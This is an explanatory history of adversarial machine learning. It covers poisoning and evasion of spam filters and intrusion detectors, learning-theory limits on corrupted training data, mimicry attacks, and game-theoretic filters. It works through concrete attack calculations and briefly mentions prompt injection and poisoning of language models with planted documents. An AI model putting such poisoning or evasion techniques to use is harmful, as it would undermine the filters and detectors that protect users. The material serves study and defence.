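# Attacks on machine learning at training time and at test time: the early taxonomies and what became of them

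## How a learning system works and where it can be attacked

A machine learning program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. At training time, while the program is still deriving its rules, an attacker who can add material to the examples can distort those rules, which is called poisoning. At test time, when the rules are finished and in use, an attacker can craft an input so that the program produces a wrong result, which is called evasion. Researchers call the study of both adversarial machine learning.

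The history below starts with 1985 results in learning theory, then covers the spam filters and network monitors of the 2000s and a 2006 taxonomy in which a Berkeley group sorted attacks along three axes. It then covers how much of that work holds for neural networks and language models, including prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input replaces its instructions.

### Learning from labelled examples

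A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to a class. A spam filter classifies email as spam or legitimate, and an intrusion detector, which watches a computer or a network for break-ins, classifies activity as intrusion or normal. In supervised learning, the learner receives a training set, a collection of examples each paired with its correct class (the label), and returns a classifier that reproduces those labels as well as it can.

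The learner works on numbers, so someone must first choose features, the measurable properties that represent the input. For mail, the usual choice is one feature per word in the dictionary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. This discards much of the information in the message. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless rearrangement, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine distinct words. A filter that records only which words occur represents them identically, so it must put them in the same class.

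What "as well as it can" means is a matter of definition, and an earlier paper from the same group, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, gives the standard one. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the answer f(x) is when the true label is y. It is normally zero for a correct answer and never negative. Given n training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a family F of candidate rules, the learner returns

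f* = the f in F that minimises (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The learner picks the rule in F with the smallest average error on the training set. (The paper minimises the sum, which picks the same rule.) If F includes lookup tables, the learner can memorise the training set and reach an average error of zero, but be useless on a new message. This failure is called overfitting. The common precautions are to keep F simple, for instance by allowing only linear rules, which give each feature a weight and add the weights up, or to add a penalty for complicated rules to the quantity being minimised.

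Each possible input corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the border between them is the decision boundary. An evasion attack alters an input so that its point crosses the boundary, while a poisoning attack alters the training data so that the classifier learns a different boundary.

Errors come in two kinds. Security researchers call the harmful class "positive", so a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter takes for spam, and a false negative is a spam message that the filter lets through. The two are rarely equally bad. Graham (2002) wrote in *A Plan for Spam* that for most users, missing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he later argued that an academic filter from 1998 had gone unused because of its results. It caught 92% of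 spam, but its 1.16% false positive rate meant losing a lot of legitimate mail, roughly one message in 86. False alarms are also a problem in intrusion detection. Users soon learn to ignore a detector that keeps raising them, as Lane (1998) pointed out in *Machine Learning Techniques for the Domain of Anomaly Detection for Computer Security*, so its correct alarms become useless too.

An attacker may want either kind of error. A virus writer wants a false negative, but Barreno and colleagues also imagine a merchant who wants false positives, so that a detector blocks a competitor's customers as intruders.

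### A spam filter small enough to work by hand

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described one of the first learned spam filters, which used naive Bayes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a message is spam, given its words, is proportional to P(words | spam) · P(spam). P(spam) is easy to estimate as the share of mail that is spam. P(words | spam) is nearly impossible to estimate directly, because almost every message is a combination of words that nobody has sent before. Naive Bayes gets around this by assuming that words occur independently within each class, so the probability of the combination is the product of the probabilities of the single words.

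The assumption is false ("money" and "back" tend to turn up together), and Sahami and colleagues did not trust the resulting probabilities to be accurate, but the filter still sorted mail well. They trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. With words alone as features, it caught 94.3% of the junk but misclassified 6.6% of the legitimate mail. With about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other features added, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, it caught 98.3% of the junk and misclassified no legitimate messages. The test was small, and 88% of the messages in the collection were junk, but it was enough to show that the approach was practical.

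Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of the odds that a message is spam equals a starting term, ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)], plus one weight for each word:

weight of a word = ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

These weights are log-odds. A positive weight means that the word is commoner in spam, a negative one that it is commoner in legitimate mail. Here is an invented filter with a vocabulary of five words:

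| Word | Weight | What the weight means |
|---|---|---|
| free | +2.0 | 7.4 times as common in spam |
| watch | +1.5 | 4.5 times as common in spam |
| thanks | −1.4 | 4.1 times as common in legitimate mail |
| meeting | −1.2 | 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail |
| agenda | −1.0 | 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting term is zero, and the filter ignores any word outside the list. Unlike a full naive Bayes filter with yes-or-no features, this one doesn't use absent words as evidence. The threshold is 0, and a message that scores above it goes to the spam folder. The message "free watch" scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the filter classifies it as spam, at odds of about 33 to 1.

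The threshold is a choice about which errors to tolerate. Sahami and colleagues wanted to protect legitimate mail, so their filter classified a message as junk only when its probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. On the small filter's scale, that threshold is 6.9, so "free watch" would go to the inbox.

Each word's weight comes from counting how many spam and legitimate messages contain it. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 of each, and "free" occurs in 370 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. The ratio is 7.4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, 2.0. Graham's filter did much the same with about 4,000 messages of each kind from his own mail. It combined the probabilities of the fifteen words in a message that were furthest from neutral, using a formula that amounts to the sum above in different notation. He reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives,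 but this result was only for his own mail.

An attacker can act on such a filter in two places. One is the words of the message. The sender chooses every word, and each one with a negative weight lowers the score towards legitimate. Graham came across this effect when his filter passed a spam because the message happened to mention several programming languages he wrote about and a friend's surname.

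The filter can also be attacked through the mail from which it computes its weights. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 30 of the 1,000 spam messages and in 100 of the 1,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a weight of −1.2. An attacker then sends 100 more spam messages that all contain the word. The recipient marks each of them as spam, and the filter recomputes its weights. "Meeting" now occurs in 130 of 1,100 spam messages, and its weight rises to about +0.2. The filter now treats the word as evidence of spam, even though every label in the training set is correct.

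### Stationarity, and the opponents who break it

A learner minimises errors on its training set as a stand-in for errors on future inputs, which it cannot measure. This is reasonable only if future inputs resemble the training data. Formally, the stationarity assumption is that the training data and later inputs come from the same probability distribution. An attacker can violate this assumption by changing either the training data or the inputs that arrive after training. Barreno and colleagues regard learning when the assumption is violated as the crux of secure learning.

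Stationarity often fails without any attacker. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, criticised researchers for treating spam as a fixed set of texts to sort, and collected measurements of how much it changes. In one user's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. To keep up, the starting term in the small filter would have to vary between about −0.8 and +2.2, a difference larger than the weight of any single word. The vocabulary of spam changes too. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts suddenly became frequent in one week, and that "christmas" became frequent towards the end of the year.

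Drift of this sort occurs regardless of the filter, but spammers also change their messages in response to it. When mail programs began to block typical subject lines and then to scan the text for typical words, spammers broke the words up with stray punctuation and invisible formatting code. Some filters then stripped out these insertions and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers, aware that filters had begun to weigh words statistically, also padded their messages with ordinary English. Fawcett thought this back-and-forth was unfamiliar to most of his colleagues in data mining, who were used to analysing their data and deploying the result without expecting the source of the data to react.

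This is why the study of attacks on learning developed around spam filters and intrusion detectors, which were among the first learning systems with real opponents, as arguably were fraud detectors. In most text classification, the writers have no interest in defeating the classifier, but a spammer earns money by getting past the filter and can try again the same day.

The obvious way to handle an opponent who keeps changing is to keep training the filter. Adaptation was the main reason for using machine learning against spam. Sahami and colleagues argued that users would constantly have to retune hand-written rules, whereas a learned filter could adapt as junk mail changed. Graham proposed that mail programs have two delete buttons, one of them for spam, and add each deleted message to the matching training collection. If spammers misspelled a word to hide it, the filter would soon treat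 the misspelling as stronger evidence of spam than the word itself.

That works against a spammer who is only trying to hide, but it also lets him write part of the training set, since whatever he sends ends up in the counts. The 2006 paper from Berkeley discusses this problem under the heading of online learning, in which a system keeps training while in use. An online learner changes its rule over time by design, so an adversary has a chance to steer the change, and he may be hard to detect if he does it gradually.

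Designers of intrusion detectors had met this difficulty earlier. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) described a system built at SRI International that learned each user's habits over time and reported departures from them. Such a detector has to keep learning because people change their habits, and it would otherwise raise a great many false alarms. But it can also learn from the behaviour of an intruder who has got into an account. Lane, who worked on detectors that learn from the commands a user types, called this the hostile training problem. The worst case he considered was an intruder who knows the learned model perfectly and misleads it through a planned series of innocent-looking actions. Lane's detector also had to learn from normal behaviour alone, since nobody can collect examples of every possible intruder, so it had no hostile examples to compare a suspicious change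 against.

Many researchers call a break-in an attack, but the 2006 Berkeley paper uses "attack" only for an action against the learner and calls an action against the computer an "intrusion". In these terms, an attack on a detector may be preparation for a later intrusion.

### Threat models

We can judge whether a learning system is secure only after specifying the attacker. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

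The attacker's goal determines which errors count. The attacker may want spam to reach the inbox or legitimate mail to land in the spam folder, and may want this for one particular message or for any message.

How much the attacker knows is harder to decide, because defenders are tempted to assume too little. Graham thought that anyone proposing a filter should have to say how well spammers could get past it "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". The Berkeley papers follow standard practice in computer security and assume that the learning algorithm is public. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues go further and often assume that the attacker also knows some or all of the information in the training set, on the grounds that it is better to overestimate an opponent than to underestimate him. The weights may stay secret for a while, but a system gives information away when it tells people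 it has refused them. An attacker who knows the type of rule may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out where the boundary lies. Graham's own defence was to train each filter on its owner's mail. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost as a password to his inbox, and a spammer who tuned his messages on somebody else's filter could not have found that out.

Capability covers what the attacker can change, and how much of it. At training time, this includes what fraction of the training set he contributes, and whether he can choose the labels of his examples or a person checks them by hand. An attacker who controls the whole training set leaves the learner little to learn from, so the cases worth studying are those where he controls only part of it. His control over test-time inputs has limits too. Someone who sends hostile traffic over a network controls the packets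 as they leave his machine, but routers on the way may alter or reorder them.

A threat model for the small filter might describe a spammer who wants "free watch" to reach the inbox. He knows that the filter is naive Bayes but has to guess the weights. He can put any words in his own messages and send as many as he wants, but he can't alter the recipient's legitimate mail or control which button the recipient presses. If he obtains the weights, he can calculate the fewest words he needs to add. If he instead wants the recipient to miss the meeting invitation, he will do better to alter the word counts the filter learns from.

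## Corrupted training examples in learning theory, 1985–1993

The more of a training set an attacker controls, the more harm he can do, and beyond some point no learner can succeed. In the 1980s, about ten years before the first learned spam filters, computer scientists worked out where that point lies within a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1984.

### Probably approximately correct learning

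Valiant's theory starts from a definition of successful learning that allows for a small error and a small chance of failure. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a small child who looks at a picture book while an adult says which animals are dogs. We can't demand that the child never make a mistake, because some rare breed may be missing from the book. We also can't be certain that the child will do well, because the book may happen to show a very odd selection of dogs.

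Formally, there is a true rule c, which belongs to a known family of candidate rules. Inputs come from a fixed probability distribution that the learner doesn't know. The learner receives independent examples with their correct labels and returns a rule h, whose error is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a new input from the same distribution. The learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, whatever the true rule and the distribution,

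P[error of h ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for any ε and δ above zero that the user picks. "Approximately" refers to ε, the error we are willing to accept, and "probably" to δ, the chance of exceeding it.

With clean data and a finite family of N rules, a few lines of algebra show how many examples are enough. A rule with an error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m examples in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad rule fits all the data is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

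m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and a learner with that many examples can return any rule that fits them all. Take rules such as "contains 'free' and does not contain 'agenda'", over 20 words. Each word can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion. For an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, 532 examples are enough. Cutting the chance of failure to 0.1% takes only 46 more.

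All this assumes that every example is genuine. Valiant dropped that assumption in 1985.

### Malicious errors

In Valiant's modified model, each example the learner requests is genuine with probability 1 − β; otherwise, an adversary replaces it with anything he likes, including inputs that would never occur naturally. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions was feasible only when β was very small.

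*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, appeared as a conference paper in 1988 and in a journal in 1993. It uses an adversary to cover the worst case of accidental errors, not to represent a real attacker. Its examples are a teacher who is occasionally wrong and communication equipment that fails in bursts. Faults of this kind follow no convenient pattern, and Valiant's model makes no assumptions about the distribution of the inputs, so Kearns and Li didn't want to make any about the errors either.

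The learner must still find a rule that does well on genuine inputs; it doesn't have to predict the corrupted data.

### The limit on corruption

Kearns and Li prove that almost any family of rules worth learning can be learned only if β is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). Their proof uses separate supplies of positive and negative examples, but it is simpler with a single supply.

Suppose that a share ε of a person's mail consists of copies of one newsletter. Two rules are possible. They agree on all other mail, but the newsletter is spam under one and legitimate under the other. The adversary knows which is true, and every time he gets to replace an example, he puts in a copy of the newsletter with the wrong label. The learner then receives examples with these probabilities:

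| Example | If the newsletter is spam | If the newsletter is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, labelled spam | (1 − β)ε | β |
| Newsletter, labelled legitimate | β | (1 − β)ε |
| Other mail, correct label | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | (1 − β)(1 − ε) |

The columns are identical when (1 − β)ε = β. Rearranged, this is ε = β(1 + ε), so β = ε/(1 + ε).

At that rate of corruption the data look the same whichever rule is true, so no learner can tell which one it is facing. Whatever rule it returns must put the newsletter in one class or the other, and in one of the two cases this is wrong for a share ε of the mail. A learner that is right 99% of the time when the newsletter is spam will be wrong 99% of the time when it is legitimate. If β is higher than ε/(1 + ε), the adversary can simply let some genuine examples through and bring the effective rate back down to the balancing point. (Kearns and Li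 require an error strictly below ε, so an error of exactly ε is a failure. If we allow "at most ε", the newsletter has to make up a shade more of the mail.)

For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or 4.76%. For example, suppose a sample of 21,000 contains 20,000 genuine examples and 1,000 copies of the newsletter planted by the adversary. The newsletter also makes up 5% of the genuine examples, or 1,000, so the learner sees 2,000 copies, half with each label. The corruption rate has to be roughly below the target error. A target of 1% tolerates less than 0.99% corruption, and a target of 10% tolerates less than 9.1%.

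The proof assumes that the learned rule gives a fixed answer for each input. A rule that classifies the newsletter by coin toss is wrong on only half the copies in either case, so the newsletter must make up 2ε of the mail to defeat it. The same algebra then gives a limit of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1% for a target of 5%. The limit is still proportional to ε when ε is small.

Collecting more mail doesn't help, because a larger sample has the same split. Even below the limit, learning can require many more examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that it takes at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where ε is the target error, Δ is the gap between the actual rate of corruption and the limit, and d (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how rich the family of rules is. With a target error of 5%, raising the corruption rate from 4% to 4.7% makes the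 first term about 150 times as large.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that on some distribution of examples, every learner fails at this rate of corruption, but it does not show that 4.8% of bad mail will ruin a given filter. To do that, an attacker would have to find a class of mail as finely balanced as the newsletter and also get the wrong labels onto his messages. However, a poor learner can fail even below the limit, and the later attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes needed relatively few messages.

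### What a learner can achieve

Kearns and Li also show that a learner can tolerate corruption within a constant factor of the limit. If the corruption rate β is below ε/4, any rule that disagrees with no more than a share ε/2 of a large enough sample has an error below ε. The true rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, which make up less than ε/4 of the data. A rule with an error of ε or more disagrees with at least 3ε/4 of the data, even if the adversary makes every planted example agree with it, so a threshold of ε/2 separates the two. For a target error of 5%, this guarantees success when less than 1.25% of the examples are corrupted.

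Finding such a rule may require trying every candidate, which is impractical when there are billions. Some families of rules allow a faster method. If the correct label depends only on how many of the features are present, the learner can count the positive and negative examples for each number and choose the more common label. This tolerates corruption in proportion to ε. For conjunctions like the "free" and "agenda" rule, Kearns and Li found no fast algorithm that did as well. They showed that a fast algorithm that came close to the limit and returned a conjunction would also yield a better approximation for set cover, a hard problem in combinatorial optimisation.

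They did find a general method for making an ordinary learning algorithm more tolerant of corrupt examples. The method runs the algorithm many times on small fresh batches of data, in the hope that at least one batch is clean, then tests all the resulting rules on a further sample and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest examples. If 1.2% of examples are corrupt and each batch holds 500, roughly one batch in 400 is clean. The method doesn't need to identify the bad examples, but it tolerates less corruption as the batches grow.

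A learner that sees only positive examples tolerates much less corruption. For conjunctions over n features, the limit falls below ε/(n − 1), which is 0.26% for 20 features and a target error of 5%. The learner sees no negative examples that could contradict a planted one, so it can't distinguish the planted example from a rare genuine one. This is a problem for intrusion detectors such as Lane's, which learned from normal behaviour alone, although they didn't learn conjunctions, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them.

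### Random errors do much less harm

Kearns and Li use the term "classification noise" for random labeling errors, such as those of a careless person who labels mail and sometimes presses the wrong button. In this model, which they take from Angluin and Laird, each label flips independently with probability η and the inputs are unchanged. Learning remains possible at any noise rate η below one half.

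Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains this by the fact that random noise preserves the ordering of the rules. A rule with true error e disagrees with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total is

(1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e

which increases with e as long as η is below one half. The rule that looks best on noisy data is therefore still the best one, given enough data. At 40% noise, the true rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 41%. The difference is small but it is there. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 106,000 examples are enough to measure one rule's disagreement to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence. Random noise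 costs data, but malicious noise can make the task impossible.

The difference comes from where the wrong labels fall. The newsletter accounts for 1,050 of the 21,000 messages. Random noise at 4.76% flips about 50 of its labels, so a majority vote still recovers the correct one. The adversary, limited to the same 4.76%, planted all 1,000 of its wrong labels on the newsletter.

The ability to choose where the errors fall therefore matters most. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, and shows that learning is no harder against him than against random noise. He gets only 4.76% of the newsletters, so even if he flips all their labels, most newsletters are still labelled correctly. An adversary who can look through the whole sample and pick which examples to overwrite, a model theorists call nasty noise, is stronger than the one in Valiant's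 model. In a clean sample of 20,000 messages, he can split the labels of the 1,000 newsletters evenly by flipping 500 of them, or 2.5% of the sample.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from "adversarial" noise. It is therefore much easier for a filter to cope with its users' mistakes than with an attacker.

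### Robust statistics

Statisticians had been working on a similar problem since the 1960s in robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reasonable when a small part of the data comes from the wrong source. Peter Huber and Frank Hampel developed much of the field. Barreno and colleagues explained in 2010 that statisticians assume most of the data follow a known model and treat the rest as adversarial to bound its effect.

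The usual example compares the mean with the median. Nine messages with lengths of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 kilobytes have a mean and a median of 7. If an attacker replaces the longest message with one of 1,000 kilobytes, the mean jumps to about 117 and the median stays at 7. The median will still lie between 3 and 11 if he replaces any four of the messages, but he can set it to any value if he replaces five.

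The breakdown point is the share of the data that an attacker must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single value is enough to do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

The influence function describes the effect of a small amount of contamination before that point. It is the change in the estimate when a tiny share β of the data is placed at the value z, divided by β. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean, which grows without limit as z does. For the median, its size is 1/(2f), where f is the density of the data at the median. Its sign depends only on which side of the median z lies, so a message of a million kilobytes moves the median no more than one of 12 kilobytes.

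The median's breakdown point of one half and the 4.76% limit measure different things. The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted data at which the damage becomes unlimited, and the median is already slightly wrong at much smaller fractions. If 10% of the data are planted at the high end, the median of the whole lies at the 55.6th percentile of the genuine data, which for a normal distribution is about 0.14 standard deviations too high. As in PAC learning, some error in proportion to the corruption is unavoidable.

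This becomes serious when there are many features. If we take the median of each of 10,000 independent features separately, the same 10% of planted points can push every median up by 0.14 standard deviations, and the combined distance is 0.14 × √10,000, or 14. Statisticians knew of estimators that avoid this growth, but the time needed to compute them rose exponentially with the number of features. In 2016, computer scientists found the first ones that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. One approach uses the fact that planted points can't pull the mean far in any direction without also adding excess spread in that direction. The algorithm finds the direction with the most excess spread, discards extreme points along it and repeats until no direction stands out.

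In similar work on classifiers, *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) studies linear rules like the small spam filter's, with the threshold fixed at zero. It proves that an algorithm can learn them in polynomial time with corruption up to a constant times ε, even under nasty noise. The number of examples needed is on the order of the number of features divided by ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the theorem requires an assumption about how the genuine inputs are distributed, which Valiant, like Kearns and Li, had tried to avoid.

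### An adversary with no purpose

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues called Kearns and Li's work the earliest theoretical treatment of learning with an adversary that they knew of. When they sorted the literature by type of attack in 2010, they had to list it under all four types of training-time attack. Kearns and Li had not classified attacks. Their adversary wants only to make the learner fail, so their bound covers both an attacker who wants spam let through and one who wants legitimate mail blocked. They measure false positives and false negatives separately but hold both to the same ε, whereas Graham thought one was ten times as bad as the other.

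The adversary also has no particular victim. PAC error is an average over all inputs, so an attack on one message barely changes it. If an attacker wants a filter to block a single meeting invitation that accounts for one message in 10,000, a filter that does so and gets everything else right has an error of 0.01%, and by the PAC definition it has learned very well. Requiring an error below 0.01% would rule out that filter, but the theorem would then allow less than one planted example in 10,000.

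Later work also made the corrupted fraction of the training set seem a less natural measure of an attacker's strength, because it found that a roughly fixed number of planted documents was enough to attack a language model.

In Kearns and Li's model, the adversary acts only during training. They evaluate the learned rule on uncorrupted inputs from the original distribution, so their model doesn't cover a sender who rewrites his message to get past a spam filter, as most spammers did.

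## Evading intrusion detectors and spam filters, 2002–2005

An attacker who has no access to the training data can still choose what to send. In 2002, two groups independently showed how an intruder could hide a break-in from a detector that had learned what normal activity looks like. In 2004 and 2005, work on spam filters moved from trial and error to algorithms that find the smallest change needed to get a message past the filter.

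### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file or send data over a network. Stide, a detector from the University of New Mexico, learned which short sequences of consecutive system calls a program makes in normal use and raised an alarm at any sequence it hadn't learned. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion describe its purpose as detecting attacks on programs with root privileges, which give full control of the computer.

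Imagine a detector of this kind that looks at three calls at a time, and a program whose normal activity consists of two sequences:

- open, read, read, close
- read, read, write, close

An intruder who has taken over the program wants it to open a file and write to it. The sequence "open, write, close" is new, so the detector raises an alarm. He adds two reads and ignores what they return, which gives "open, read, read, write, close". Every run of three calls in this sequence also occurs in a normal sequence. The run "open, read, read, write" does not, but the detector doesn't check four calls together.

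In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) evaded stide with real attacks on two Unix programs, passwd and traceroute. They rewrote the attacks to achieve the same ends through different system calls, so that the shortest unfamiliar run of calls was longer than stide's window. A longer window would have caught these versions, but longer runs are also more varied, so the detector would need more normal activity to learn from or would raise more false alarms.

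The term "mimicry attack" comes from *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, in which Wagner and Soto broke a similar detector named pH. Their method looks for sequences that accomplish the intrusion and that the detector also accepts. They described the set of intrusive sequences and the set of accepted ones with finite automata, simple abstract machines that accept or reject sequences, so a computer can search for an overlap and no one has to guess at disguises. Barreno and colleagues point out that a detector may appear to perform well when tested against a known exploit and still miss a slightly altered version of it.

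Designers responded by recording more about each system call, such as the point in the program that made it and the chain of functions active at the time. In 2005, *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, presented a way to evade these detectors too.

### Padding spam with innocent words

A spammer has an easier job than an intruder because his message doesn't have to run as a program and he can add any words he likes. Graham argued in 2002 that adding words wouldn't help a spammer much, since the words that most strongly suggest legitimate mail are different for each recipient and the spammer doesn't know them.

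Opinion in the industry followed commercial interest, as Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, observed. Postini and Cloudmark sold filters of other kinds and claimed that added words defeated Bayesian ones, while Process Software sold a Bayesian filter and claimed that they had little effect. (The "poisoning" in his title covers any use of added words. Most of the attacks he discusses leave the training data alone, so they are evasion.)

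Graham-Cumming had tested two attacks in 2004 on POPFile, the Bayesian filter he worked on. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message without getting any feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages reached the inbox. In the active attack, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. He used these notifications to train another Bayesian filter to identify which random words helped a message get through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. He thought the active attack was impractical, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

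Wittel and Wu reported better results for the spammer the same year against one filter, SpamBayes. According to Graham-Cumming, adding either 100 random words or 50 common English words was enough to get a spam past it. Neither kind of padding worked against another filter, CRM-114.

The SpamBayes developers doubted the result. One of them pointed out that common words should have had nearly neutral scores, which SpamBayes ignores. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test message's header had only a sender and a subject, so the filter lost much of the evidence it normally uses. The spam and the legitimate mail also seemed to come from different collections, and Wittel and Wu had removed "spammy" words from their list of common words. These choices may have weakened the filter and strengthened the attack.

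These tests don't show how well the best possible attack would do. An attack with random words may fail only because the spammer picked bad words.

### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made this a mathematical problem by describing spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, each with its own gains and losses. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates adversarial machine learning from this paper, although it also mentions earlier work on fooling fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes. The mimicry attacks also predate the 2004 paper by two years.

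Classifier receives a utility U_C(guess, truth) for each message. In the experiments, the utility is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for missing a spam, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. Classifier may also have to pay to measure a feature. That cost is negligible for words in an email, but Dalvi and colleagues were also considering uses such as counter-terrorism, where collecting one more fact about a person may take staff and expensive equipment.

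Adversary receives 20 for every spam that gets through, and incurs a cost of W_i(x_i, x_i′) for changing feature i from x_i to x_i′. The cost can represent money spent or the sales a spammer loses by making his pitch less clear. Adversary can alter only his own messages, and only after training.

Suppose a message x scores above the filter's threshold by an amount gap(x). For each change he might make, the spammer knows the drop in score and the cost. He must then

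minimise the total cost of his changes, subject to: total drop in score ≥ gap(x)

with at most one change per feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it if it costs less than the 20 he stands to gain, and otherwise sends the message unaltered.

The small filter from the first section gives "free watch" a score of 3.5 and blocks anything above 0. If the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each, he starts with the most negative words. "Thanks" (−1.4) takes the score to 2.1, "meeting" (−1.2) to 0.9 and "agenda" (−1.0) to −0.1, so the message gets through at the minimum cost of 3.

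Taking the best word first works because every added word counts the same. It can fail if the spammer instead wants to add as few letters as possible. For example, the message "watch" scores 1.5. "Thanks" lowers the score most per letter and "meeting" is next, and together they bring the score below zero with 13 letters. But "thanks" and "agenda" also do so, with only 12. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value to meet a limit as well as possible. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

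In practice, this barely protects the filter. Dalvi and colleagues round the weights to a fixed grid and build the answer from the solutions to smaller problems. With steps of 0.1, "watch" has to lose 15 units. The algorithm takes one word at a time and records the lowest cost of losing each number of units from 1 to 15 with the words considered so far. Each new word requires only a comparison with the costs already recorded. The running time grows with the gap in units times the number of possible changes, and a finer grid gives a more exact answer. From 2012 on, attacks on more complicated classifiers used gradients to find the changes that help most.

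### The filter's reply

Classifier can run the same calculation. If it knows how the spammer disguises his messages, it can ask which originals could have led to the message in front of it. Legitimate senders disguise nothing, so only the probability of the message under spam changes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′

The five-word message "free watch thanks meeting agenda" could have come from eight different originals. The spammer might have started from "free watch" with none, one or two of the three innocent words already in it. Each of these seven originals scores above zero and needs all its missing words to get through. He might also have written all five words to begin with and left the message unchanged. These eight originals account for all spam that contains "free" and "watch", and all of it arrives as the same five-word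 message.

Now suppose that each innocent word occurs in 10% of legitimate mail, as "meeting" did in the earlier count. Under naive Bayes, only one in 1,000 legitimate messages that contain "free" and "watch" should also contain all three innocent words. The original filter gave "free watch" odds of 33 to 1 of being spam. The new filter gives the padded version odds of about 33,000 to 1, because the padding that fooled the old filter is now the strongest evidence of spam in the message.

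A real message has too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the sum over them, and found that the lower bound worked well enough. It counts only originals that differ from the message in a single feature.

They tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 letters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. With a penalty of 10 for each blocked legitimate message, the two filters missed this many of the 481 spam messages:

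| What the spammer does | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words, at a cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words made ordinary naive Bayes useless, but the new filter restored performance. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, with none in the two added-word tests and one in the synonym test, compared with two for naive Bayes. It took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average.

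However, the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's model assumed. The method assumes that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. They also assumed that the training data were clean. More importantly, the filter gets the last move, because the spammer disguises his messages to get past the old filter and the new filter is designed to detect that disguise.

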